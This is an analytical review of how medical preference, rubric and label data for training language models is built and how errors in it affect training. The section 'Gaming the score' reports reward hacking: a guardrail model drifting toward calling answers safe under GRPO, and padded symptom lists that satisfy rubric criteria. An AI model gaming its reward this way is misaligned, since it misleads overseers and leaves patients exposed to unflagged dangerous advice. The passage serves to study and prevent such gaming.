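Open medical preference data was scarce in 2024. In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to produce it in bulk. They gathered about 410,000 medical instructions from exam questions, research abstracts, online consultations and model-written tasks. GPT-3.5 scored the instructions for difficulty, and the team used roughly 100,000 of the highest-scoring ones for the preference data. Eight models answered each instruction: two from OpenAI, five open models and the team's own fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 then scored and ranked the answers. The model calls for the whole project cost about $20,000.

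Eight answers to an instruction make 28 possible pairs, so 100,000 instructions could yield 2.8 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs whose answers had different scores, which left about 1.8 million. GPT-4 must therefore have given both answers the same score in about a third of the pairs.

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues used one pair per instruction, with the top-ranked answer as the preferred one and a random answer from the rest as the rejected one. If several answers tied for first place, they chose GPT-4's. This tie-break pushes the model towards GPT-4's style, whether or not GPT-4's answer is better. Because GPT-4 might favour its own answers, they used a newer version of it as the judge, but two versions of one model probably share many preferences.

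Three people with at least three years of biomedical research experience checked 1,000 pairs, about one in every 1,800. They kept 777, dropping pairs where no two of them agreed or both answers were wrong. Their preference differed from GPT-4's in 163 of the 777, or 21%. The 777 pairs became a test for reward models, so the training pairs were not checked this way.

After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.9% on nine sets of exam questions. DPO on the medical pairs and some general ones raised this slightly, to 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the preference data and used it to label new answers from the 8-billion-parameter model. DPO on those labels gave an average of 77.5%, so the reward model added almost nothing on this measure. Exam scores don't measure whether the model's written advice to patients improved.

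### Lay users and physicians

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 103,575 existing questions, each with competing answers and a preference label, from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, and a similar dataset. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical questions. The existing labels mostly reflected the judgement of ordinary users, so three physicians independently judged each pair again.

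All three physicians chose the same answer for 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Their labels matched the original public labels only 60–64% of the time, so a developer who trained on those labels unchanged would be using preferences that a given physician would reverse in more than a third of cases.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. They may be right, but their figures don't establish it. Any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time, counting a two-to-one split among three physicians as one agreeing pair out of three. That is only about eight points more often than a physician and a lay user agreed. Users who wanted the same things as physicians but judged less accurately could produce the same numbers. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, physicians pick it 82% of the time and users 69%, and all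 errors are independent. Two physicians would then agree on 70% of pairs, and a physician and a user on 62%. To show that preferences differ, a study would need to find a kind of answer that users reliably choose and physicians reliably reject.

The reported kappa is also puzzling. Lyu and colleagues give 0.47 for the three physicians together and 0.42 to 0.51 for pairs of them. If the physicians could only choose one answer or the other, and each side won about equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5, and any imbalance would raise it. The largest kappa that fits 55.2% unanimity is then

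```
share of agreeing pairings = 0.552 + 0.448 / 3 = 0.70
largest kappa              = (0.70 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40
```

A kappa of 0.47 would need about 60% unanimity. A third option, such as a tie, could explain the gap. If physicians had called a tie about 7% of the time, chance agreement would fall to about 0.44 and kappa would be 0.47. The UltraMedical checkers evidently could reject both answers, but Lyu and colleagues mention no such option. A third option should also have produced a few three-way splits, and they don't report any. They may instead have collected graded preferences ("slightly better", "much better") and used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. Agreement was moderate at best on either figure.

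### Turning verdicts into criteria

Lyu and colleagues used the majority verdict for each pair to write a rubric. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that could explain the choice. One physician marked wrong, vague or missing criteria, and a second audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round of review. About 75% of the rubrics needed one round, 15% needed two and 9% needed three.

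The work took 111 physicians a total of 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, or about $15,000. Lyu and colleagues give this as the time for "these activities" after describing both the labelling and the rubric review, and they don't break it down. The average is 5.4 minutes per question. Each question needed three verdicts and about 2.7 rubric reviews (an average of 1.34 rounds, with two physicians per round). If the hours cover everything, each verdict or review took less than a minute on average. If they cover only the rubrics, each review took about two minutes, which is still short for reading a question, two chatbot answers and up to 20 criteria.

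Lyu and colleagues then looked for patterns across the rubrics. With physicians, they sorted questions by urgency, by how much information was missing, by whether the person asking was a professional, and by task. GPT-5.1 assigned the rubrics to these categories, software grouped similar criteria, and GPT-5.1 condensed each group into one sentence. Physicians edited the results into 119 principles. One principle is that when a question can't be settled without an examination or a test, the response should say so, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and offer a safe next step.

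GPT-5.1 can write a rubric for a new question without a physician. It classifies the question, looks up the matching principles (22.9 on average) and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria. It would probably classify the potassium question, for example, as a lay request to interpret a test, with a possible emergency. Lyu and colleagues made rubrics this way for 16,872 more questions, taken from ChatDoctor's online consultations and from MedQuAD. They describe all of these as real users' queries, but MedQuAD's questions and answers come from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health.

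### What the rubrics taught

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on each set of rubrics. Qwen3-32B judged whether the answers met the criteria. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate test based on patient records and expert-written scenarios.

| Source of the rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
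| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

The drafts raised the score on HealthBench Hard by 16.0 points, and the physicians' revisions added another 1.7. The revisions helped more on HealthBench as a whole and on reasoning, but the score for safety and ethics fell by 3.6 points. Lyu and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The comparison also understates the physicians' contribution, because GPT-5.1 wrote its drafts to explain the physicians' verdicts. A fairer test of the physicians' overall value would include drafts based on the lay labels or on no labels.

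The principles did about as well as rubrics that physicians had checked one by one. This result is the most useful one for a developer with a small budget, since physicians can carefully edit 119 sentences in the time it takes to skim a few thousand rubrics.

The score of a larger Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard. This was higher than OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) but lower than Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), a medical model of similar size. Newer commercial models, such as Muse Spark, do better.

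Lyu and colleagues stopped training when scores levelled off, usually within 20 steps of 64 items each. If those items were questions, the model usually saw at most 1,280 of the 7,034, less than a fifth, and most of the physicians' rubrics never affected it directly. In a separate experiment with much longer training, they varied the number of questions while holding total computation fixed. Scores rose steadily from 1,000 questions to 20,000, so training on more questions helped more than repeating the same ones.

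The researchers had first tried plain supervised fine-tuning. They split HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 held-out ones. For each training question, they gave GPT-5.1 the rubric and a physician's ideal answer, and had it write three answers designed to score well. Fine-tuning on these 9,000 examples raised the small model's score on the training questions from 41.3% to about 52%. Its score on the held-out questions fluctuated without lasting improvement.

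A likely reason is that an answer written to satisfy one rubric is full of details that suit one patient. The model can memorise that this question calls for a warning about heart rhythm without learning when to give such a warning. Reinforcement learning makes the model find good answers itself, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier comparison of the two methods. But Lyu and colleagues ran the pilot on different questions from the later experiments, so the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

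A model can also use the principles without training, by writing criteria for a question and then checking and revising its own draft against those criteria. This raised HealthBench Hard scores for several models, though the improvement levelled off after a few revisions.

### Keeping danger out of the total

The rubric for the potassium question had four positive criteria worth 24 points. Suppose a long answer meets all four but adds that ibuprofen is fine for the patient's sore back. Ibuprofen can raise potassium further and strain the kidneys, particularly in someone taking lisinopril, so the rubric deducts 8 points. A short answer only tells the patient to call the prescriber today and names the emergency symptoms.

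| | Positive points | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answer, recommends ibuprofen | 24 | −8 | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| Short answer, no dangerous advice | 15 | 0 | 15/24 = 0.63 |

The dangerous answer wins. A larger penalty would reverse this result, but another rubric with more positive points would bring the problem back.

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the trade by keeping safety separate from the other points. Its rubrics have three parts: weighted criteria for accuracy and completeness, bonus criteria for qualities such as empathy, and safety violations. The answer with fewer violations always ranks higher. The weighted criteria break ties, and the bonus criteria break any that remain. Under this rule, the short answer ranks higher no matter how many points the long one earns.

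GRPO needs a single number, so for training they compute

```
r = min(S1 + α · S2, 1 + β) − λ · S3,    with λ ≥ 1 + β
```

S1 is the weighted score from 0 to 1, S2 counts the bonuses and S3 counts the violations. The constant α sets the value of each bonus, β limits how far bonuses can raise the score above 1, and λ is the penalty for each violation. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, the ibuprofen answer can score at most 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, while the short answer gets 0.63. At that λ, a dangerous answer that otherwise earns full marks would tie with a safe answer that contains nothing useful, so λ should be slightly larger than the formula's minimum.

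Geng and colleagues at the health subsidiary of the Chinese company iFlytek built ProMedical-Preference-50k from 823,703 items in open datasets. After removing near-duplicates and questions that DeepSeek-R1 rated too easy or too hard, they had 51,990 instructions. Three strong models answered each, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met. Medical professionals corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected ones became examples in Gemini's next prompt. In the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review.

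Experts agreed with 93.2% of GPT-4.1's decisions. If errors were independent, about half of all answers judged on ten criteria would still have at least one wrong decision. The direction of the errors matters most for a veto, because a judge that is too strict would push the model toward saying little, while one that is too lenient would let dangerous advice through. The paper is inconsistent about that direction. It defines a false positive as a safe answer wrongly flagged as a violation, and counts 64% of the errors as false positives. That would make GPT-4.1 too strict, but Geng and colleagues conclude that it was too lenient.

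Licensed physicians labelled a separate test of 795 questions and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, far above ClinAlign's 0.47. They checked answers against written criteria, whereas the ClinAlign physicians decided which answer was better overall. Shared criteria don't guarantee agreement, though, as HealthBench showed.

The team then trained a reward model on the dataset. For each criterion, the model estimates which of two answers meets it better, so a pair with ten criteria becomes ten training examples. On the physicians' test, it ranked 86.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5 and 64.3% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. It found 86.8% of safety violations, while GPT-5 found 73.9%. The test came from the same pipeline as the training data, which favours the trained model. Even so, it missed about one violation in eight, and the veto doesn't apply to violations the model misses.

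In their abstract, Geng and colleagues attribute gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety to reinforcement learning. Those figures match the reward model's lead over untrained Qwen3-8B as a judge of answers, and they don't measure how much safer the answers became for patients. In a more modest comparison, the researchers relabelled the pairs from UltraMedical with ProMedical rubrics and trained Qwen3-8B on them. Its score on UltraMedical's benchmark rose from 80.5 with the original labels to 81.9 with the new ones, and to 83.6 when the pairs were split by criterion.

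### Rejected answers the model would never write

A preference pair needs a worse answer, which developers often get from a stronger model than the one they are training. If the model being trained would almost never write that answer anyway, using DPO to make it even less likely does little to change what the model writes.

*HSCR* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared rejected answers written by GPT-4o with ones produced by LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med assigned most of GPT-4o's answers a sampling probability below 0.5 and most of its own a probability above 0.6. These figures must be per-token averages or something similar, since a whole answer of ordinary length has a far smaller probability.

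HSCR creates rejected answers that reflect the model's own weaknesses. It hides 70% of the image data from the model and finds the words in the correct answer whose probabilities change most. It then replaces those words with others that depend less on the image. The rejected answer resembles what the model might produce from the text alone, such as calling a normal brain scan abnormal.

With 2,000 training items, HSCR raised scores on six groups of image questions by 2.4 to 7.0 points, with an average gain of 4.0. Using rejected answers from GPT-4o instead changed the scores by −0.6 to +1.5 points, with an average gain of 0.4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a stronger model's preferences are poorly suited to a medical model.

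However, most of that gap arises because the full method also teaches the model to rank the rejected answers against one another. When the researchers left this part out and compared only correct answers with rejected ones, the average gain fell to 1.0 point. The advantage of using the model's own mistakes is therefore closer to half a point than to four, and even the reduced version used several rejected answers per question.

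HSCR ranks a wrong answer higher if software measures its meaning as closer to the correct answer's. This needs care in medicine, because "fracture of the left hip" and "fracture of the right hip" are close by most such measures, but confusing them could send a surgeon to the wrong side.

By this reasoning, FineMedLM-o1's pairs were well designed, because the rejected answers came from the model being trained. In UltraMedical, only one of the eight candidate answers came from the model being trained. ProMedical's answers all came from much larger models. Its pairs train a reward model, so the problem appears later, when the reward model has to score answers from a small model whose mistakes it was not trained on.

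### Cues in artificial pairs

Developers can also make a worse answer by inserting an error into a good one. They then know exactly what is wrong, but the pair may contain accidental signs of which answer was altered.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes MedGuard, a guardrail model that reads another model's medical answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Its developers audited 1,339 unsafe examples from existing datasets and found that 82.3% of the errors were in the final third of the text. A guardrail trained on these examples could do well by looking for errors only in the last few sentences, but it would then miss a wrong dose in the first line. The developers therefore made new examples with errors in varied positions, including some with several errors and some with a missing warning.

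Each drug-safety pair uses the same consultation and changes only the proposed drug. In one version the drug interacts with something the patient already takes, and in the other it has no recorded interaction. The shared text omits the drug names and other hints. There are 10,000 pairs for interactions and 805 for conditions that rule a drug out.

*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) takes a similar approach to harmful requests. The same language model rewrote each harmful request and wrote a harmless one about the same condition, so that the two would not differ in style. Their average lengths were 123.5 and 123.8 characters, so length is not a cue either.

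Giving credit only when a model labels both answers in a pair correctly helps to expose guessing and reliance on cues. A model that labels at random gets half of the answers right, but gets both answers in a pair right only a quarter of the time. On one set of paired HealthBench answers, Qwen3.5-4B got both right in 31.2% of pairs before training on matched pairs, only slightly better than chance, and in 53.3% afterward.

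MedGuard's results suggest that some of the other tests may still contain cues that reveal which answers were edited. The largest version scored 97.9 (F1) on one set of safe and unsafe answers but only 59.1 on the drug interactions, where only the drug name differs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had almost the same gap, 95.9 against 57.2. Such cues could explain the gap, but interactions may also be harder to judge, and their labels are open to argument because MedGuard's developers counted even minor recorded interactions as unsafe in the training data. Licensed physicians confirmed at least 96% of the labels in samples from each part of the benchmark, but this does not show that a model needs medical knowledge to guess them.

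### Gaming the score

Reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the rubric was not meant to encourage. For example, a model could satisfy the criterion "names symptoms that call for emergency care" by attaching the same list of 30 symptoms to every answer. The judge would mark the criterion as met each time, but a patient with a potassium of 5.8 would have to search the list for the relevant symptoms, such as palpitations.

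The clearest measured case of reward hacking in medical training involves the MedGuard guardrail, not rubric-scored answers. MedGuard's developers applied GRPO to a 4-billion-parameter version that they had already fine-tuned. During training, the model increasingly called answers safe, which they describe as reward hacking. Its average F1 over 11 tests fell from 81.7 to 68.8. On drug interactions, F1 fell from 57.2 to 14.6, as would happen if the model had almost stopped flagging them. Replacing the reward with token-by-token feedback from specialised teacher models avoided the collapse and raised the average to 82.3.

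In a second training run, the model's behavior also closely matched what was rewarded. This specialist model had to check medical claims and could search a knowledge base first. It earned a bonus of 0.1 for searching at least once, even if the search found nothing, and no bonus for further searches. After training, it searched on every test question, averaging about one search per question on one of the two test sets. Its accuracy also rose, so the habit was useful here, but the same bonus would have encouraged searching even where it was pointless.

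The developers closed a similar loophole for the specialist that locates errors. It could have earned points by identifying the faulty sentence while labeling the text safe, so they gave credit for the location only when the verdict was also correct.

Rubrics for open-ended answers are harder to protect from gaming. ClinAlign's criteria are all positive, so extra text can add points and loses them only if it breaks a criterion that someone thought to include. The judge is another weak point. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B because its decisions matched GPT-4.1's 87.6% of the time, so the two differ on about one decision in eight. If some of those differences follow a pattern, such as counting "seek help if it gets worse" as naming a symptom, the model being trained will learn to exploit it. Using GPT-4.1 for the final HealthBench scores catches some of this, but not the mistakes that both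 judges make.

Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' edits reduced gaming by removing vague criteria, but they don't report measuring gaming. Their results with the unedited drafts are at least compatible with gaming, because HealthBench scores rose sharply while the reasoning score stayed at 39.2. A model that had learned to communicate more carefully without reasoning better would show the same pattern. Physicians who hadn't seen the rubric could distinguish between these explanations by comparing answers from before and after training, but the study includes no such comparison.

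## Wrong labels and what they do to training

If the reference label is wrong, a model can earn a reward for a bad answer just by matching the label. The most detailed evidence of how often this can happen in medical data, and of the damage it does, comes from MedCalc-Bench, the set of medical score calculations mentioned earlier. It has 11,100 questions, each based on a patient's case.

### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

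The cases come from published medical papers. As Ye and colleagues describe, the dataset's developers produced the labels in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 matched each case with one of 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website that many US doctors use.
2. GPT-4 read the case and picked out the values that the calculator needs.
3. A Python script, one for each calculator, turned those values into the reference label.

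A one-point error in the label for a LACE score, which estimates the risk of death or readmission after a hospital stay, can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. In one example, a man gets 4 points for four days in hospital, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for his other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, a total of 11. If GPT-4 overlooked one of those visits, the label would be 10. MedCalc-Bench accepts numerical answers within 5% of the label, so it would reject 11.

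The developers reviewed the 1,047 test questions by hand. Those questions should therefore be the more reliable part of the dataset.

### Three kinds of error

Some labels are wrong because GPT-4 misread a value. One question asks for the anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The patient is a 58-year-old man in a diabetic emergency. His case description gives no albumin level, but it does give a haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL, and GPT-4 recorded that number as his albumin. The standard formula then gives:

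```
anion gap     = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 136 − 101 − 5 = 30
corrected gap = 30 + 2.5 × (4.0 − 17.1) = −2.75
```

An albumin of 17.1 is physiologically impossible. The uncorrected anion gap of 30 is far above normal and fits a patient whose blood was dangerously acidic, but the label of −2.75 does not indicate this.

Other errors come from the scripts. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, sometimes counted one component twice. Higher scores mean a more alert patient, so the error made patients look less ill than they were.

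The remaining errors come from questions that have no valid answer. For example, GPT-3.5 matched a formula that corrects sodium for high blood sugar with a woman whose blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The script calculated a number anyway. The anion gap question is another example, and the right response is that the corrected value can't be calculated without an albumin level.

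### Auditing the labels

Ye and colleagues first checked the labels automatically. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, each test case with its label, the values GPT-4 had extracted and an explanation of the calculation, and ran it five times per question. Gemini marked the labels of 279 questions (26.6%) as wrong in at least four of the five runs. These questions covered 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician reviewed seven of them in his own field and agreed with Gemini on all seven.

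In the second stage, Gemini was given only the case and the question, so the old label couldn't influence it. It looked up the scoring rule, ran calculations in Python and could answer "unknown". The researchers accepted a new label if four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This gave them labels for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. The new label differed from the old one by more than 5% for 220 questions and was "unknown" for another 66, which together make up 27.3% of the test set.

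Three physicians among the researchers then worked out the answers to 50 disputed questions, one physician per question, in most cases without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 of the 50 (74%), and the old labels matched on 10 (20%). The researchers chose the questions from those on which the two labels differed most, so neither figure is an overall accuracy rate.

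Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to calculate, and consider this an underestimate because it excludes the 160 questions that Gemini couldn't settle. But the physicians sided with the old label in a fifth of the disputed cases they saw. If the old labels were wrong in 80% of all 286 disputed cases, that would be 229 errors, or 22% of the test set, before counting any among the unsettled questions. The researchers also counted a one-point difference on a small whole-number score as a dispute when they compared the labels, but as agreement when they compared a label with a physician's answer. The true rate could be somewhat below 27% or well above it. The similar result from the first stage adds little certainty, because both stages used the same model.

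Some disputes have no single right answer. Many cases cover weeks or months, and the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. A physician and a script can then both calculate correctly and get different numbers.

Wrong labels also distort test results. In February 2026, the researchers tested four leading models with search and code tools on the 887 questions. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% when graded against the old labels and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Part of that gain may come from the models answering in similar ways to Gemini, which had produced most of the corrected labels with the same kinds of tools.

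### Training on the old and new labels

To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, in the same order and with the same settings. The copies differed only in whether the reward came from the old labels or from Gemini's new ones. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and each answer earned 0.9 for matching the label and 0.1 for the right format.

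| Test | Trained on old labels | Trained on new labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 questions that physicians answered | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test questions, graded against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| MedQA exam questions | 78.2% | 78.4–79.2% |
| Two later versions of MedCalc-Bench | 61.6–63.0% | 63.0–64.2% |

Both models started at 28% on the physicians' questions. The gap of 13.5 points is large, but it amounts to about seven questions. The researchers give a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which must mostly reflect variation between saved versions of the two models during training, because with only 50 questions each score alone has a margin of about 14 points either way. The researchers also repeated the comparison with nine combinations of training settings, and the model trained on the new labels scored higher each time, which is better evidence that the new labels help.

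The result on the 887 questions is statistically stronger but less independent, because Gemini supplied the new labels for both training and testing. The test therefore can't reveal Gemini's labeling mistakes.

Much of the gap may also come from how often each model answers "unknown." The new training labels use "unknown" for 5.7% of the questions, or about 260. The old labels always give a value, so the model trained on them never received the main reward for answering "unknown." In the test set, "unknown" is the new label for 66 questions. If that model never gave this answer and the other gave it for all 66, these questions alone would account for 7.4 points of the measured 8.7-point gap. The researchers don't report the gap without these questions.

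On MedQA and the later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the model trained on new labels led by only 0.9 points after adjustment for the test and the sampling settings. The result is more surprising for MedCalc-Bench because the task is the same, so the lead should have been larger if better labels had made the model much better at medical calculation in general. Remaining errors in the later versions and a shortage of questions whose answer is "unknown" could each hide part of the benefit.

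The experiment clearly shows that labels alone can change what a model learns. The size of the effect may not generalize, because the study used one small model, one physician per question and one model family for relabelling.

One likely reason so many wrong labels did not do more damage is that, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight of its answers miss the label, as they probably would with the diabetic patient's −2.75. The model would be rewarded only if it made the same odd mistake as GPT-4. A faulty script is more dangerous because its errors follow a rule. The training set has about 80 questions per calculator, so a model that happens to find the faulty rule can be rewarded for it repeatedly.

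### Random and systematic errors in preferences

A similar difference appears in preference data, where the mathematics is simple. Suppose careful experts would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a fraction e of the recorded choices are flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

```
p' = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p)
```

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, p' is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds:

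```
true gap    = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20
learned gap = ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05
```

The reward model still ranks A first, but the gap has shrunk by half. Rearranging the formula shows why random errors don't reverse the ranking:

```
p' − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) · (p − 0.5)
```

As long as the fraction of flipped labels, e, is below 0.5, the measured preference rate p' stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true rate p. More data can make up for much of the lost certainty. Detecting a slight preference takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many when a fifth of the labels are flipped. But p' will still be closer to 0.5 than p is, however much data the developer collects.

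Systematic errors behave differently from random ones. Suppose labellers dislike alarming answers, and in a third of the pairs the better answer is to send the patient to hospital. If the labellers choose the worse answer in 60% of those pairs and in none of the others, 20% of all the labels are still wrong.

| Errors | Pairs | Labels flipped | Share favouring the better answer | Learned gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
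| Random | All | 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Systematic | Urgent third | 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| Systematic | Other two thirds | 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The reward model scores the worse answer higher in cases where a mistake could kill someone, and more data labeled the same way would reinforce this error. An audit that reported only an overall error rate would give 20% for both datasets.

If errors really are random, a developer can correct for them by including e in the loss:

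```
L = − log[ (1 − e) · σ(Δ) + e · (1 − σ(Δ)) ]
```

Δ is the score of the answer recorded as preferred minus the score of the other. With e set to 0.2, the correction recovers the true gap of 2.20 from an observed share of 0.74. The same correction makes things worse when the errors are systematic. In the urgent pairs, it treats the observed share of 0.42 as a weakened version of 0.37, which moves the gap from −0.32 to −0.55. In the other pairs, it pushes the scores apart without limit, because no true preference could produce a share of 0.90 if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

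### Findings missing from X-ray reports

Radiology reports contain a systematic error of this kind. Radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter to the doctor who ordered the scan. If an intensive care team wants to know whether a tube is in the right place, the report may not mention that the heart is slightly enlarged. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists reread images from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. When at least one of them thought a finding was definitely or probably present, the original report had often omitted it:

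| Finding | Missing from the original report |
| --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 14 of 32 (44%) |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) | 16 of 142 (11%) |

Counting a finding when only one radiologist saw it probably raises these rates, and the counts are small. But even a much lower rate would affect training. Suppose reports leave out 30% of effusions, and an image has a 60% chance of showing one. Reports on such images will mention an effusion 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). A model trained on these reports will not mention an effusion, although one is more likely than not to be there.

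The researchers built preference pairs from these reports. A model wrote a draft for each image, and a second language model edited it into two versions, one that mentioned a particular finding and one that didn't. The researchers used the original report to choose the preferred version, so any finding the report omitted could lead to a wrong preference.

A radiologist audited 70 of the pairs and judged 67 of the 69 rated ones usable as training data. The researchers had asked the radiologist not to penalise a version for omitting something that the original report had also omitted, so the audit shows that the editing worked but not how many preferences were wrong because of missing findings. This limit matters because the report didn't mention the finding at all in 64% of the training data. The standard for "usable" was also generous. Of the 20 audited pairs where the report recorded the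 finding as present, the radiologist judged 19 usable but only 14 of the preferred versions clinically correct. The radiologist judged most of the other six incorrect because the report had sounded too certain.

To measure the effect on training, Kobayashi and colleagues took images with known findings and hid some of those findings from the training labels. They then fine-tuned MedGemma, a medical model from Google, using ordinary DPO, Dr-DPO and their own method, PU-DPO. Dr-DPO is a general method for noisy preferences that gives less weight to pairs the model fits poorly. PU-DPO treats an unmentioned finding as unlabelled instead of absent. The table gives the share of true findings that each model reported.

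| Findings hidden | Effusion: DPO | Dr-DPO | PU-DPO | Enlarged heart: DPO | Dr-DPO | PU-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Before fine-tuning, MedGemma found 74% of the effusions and 70% of the enlarged hearts. With 30% of findings hidden, Dr-DPO left it clearly worse at finding effusions than before fine-tuning. Ordinary DPO gave uneven results, and its recovery from 0.69 to 0.73 on effusions doesn't fit the steady decline the researchers describe. PU-DPO's results hardly changed, but it raised more false alarms about enlarged hearts, correctly clearing 87% of normal images at the highest noise level compared with 91% for ordinary DPO.

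PU-DPO works by a kind of subtraction:

```
L = α · L_mention(reported) − α · L_omit(reported) + L_omit(all)
```

L_mention is the average loss for preferring the version that mentions the finding, and L_omit is the average loss for preferring the version that leaves it out. "Reported" means the images whose reports mention the finding, and α is the true share of all images that show it. The last term is the loss computed as if the finding were absent from every image. The middle term subtracts the part of that loss that comes from images where the finding is present, using the reported cases to stand in for the unreported ones.

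This depends on knowing α and on the reported cases resembling the unreported ones, both of which are hard to establish outside an experiment. In the tests with hidden findings, the researchers chose the images, so they could supply the exact value of α, and they hid findings at random, so the reported cases were representative of the hidden ones. In a test of real omissions, on 500 CheXpert images that five radiologists had labelled, the unreported enlarged hearts looked measurably different from the reported ones, and PU-DPO recovered no more of them than ordinary DPO did. Results for the other two findings were more promising, but Kobayashi and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish a consistent improvement.

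### Labels that models extract from images

Developers can also have models describe the images directly instead of relying on reports. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MM-NeuroOnco* for 24,726 brain scan images, from which they built about 200,000 instructions. The tumour types came from existing datasets. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 each recorded other features, such as the tumour's margins or swelling around it. The researchers kept a label if the two models agreed and left the field empty if they contradicted each other. If one model recorded mild swelling and the other moderate, the label became "present". A third model could delete labels but not add any.

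A manual check of 136 fields found that 89.7% of the labels were correct and that the omission rate was 17.65%. The researchers don't say whether the checkers were radiologists. The images have an average of 2.4 of these labels each, or roughly 59,000 in total, so about 6,000 labels would be wrong if 10.3% were incorrect throughout. If the errors were independent, nearly a quarter of the images would have at least one.

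Requiring two models to agree removes many random mistakes, but the instructions gave both models the known diagnosis. If it was a tumour, the models had to record a visible lesion even in a blurred image. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in their second stage by hiding the old label from Gemini.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.1% on a separate set of multiple-choice questions about brain scans, whose answers did not come from a language model. Fine-tuning on the new data raised this to 40.0%, and to 51.4% when the examples included reasoning based on the extracted features. Guo and colleagues didn't train a version on corrected labels, so it isn't known how much the label errors lowered the scores.

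### Errors in medical exam sets

In *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), ten licensed physicians reviewed sampled items in their own specialties and answered yes or no on whether each was factually correct. They judged only 70% of the items from MedQA correct, although exam questions should have more reliable answers because examiners wrote them and decided the answers in advance. The figures were 73% for MedBench and 78% for MedJourney, two Chinese collections, and 86% for the researchers' own dataset.

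The MedQA figure probably overstates the share of wrong reference labels. If 30% were wrong, a model that always gave the correct answer would score only about 70%, yet the small Qwen models in the MedCalc-Bench experiment scored 78–79%. They may have learned some of the exam's mistakes, but the physicians probably also rejected questions for other reasons. Some questions may have been ambiguous or out of date, and reviewers in China may follow different guidelines from the US examiners who wrote them. The researchers also had an interest in showing that their own dataset was more accurate. Their result is a good reason to check exam questions before using them as rewards, but it doesn't show how many labels need changing.

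### Filtering and relabelling

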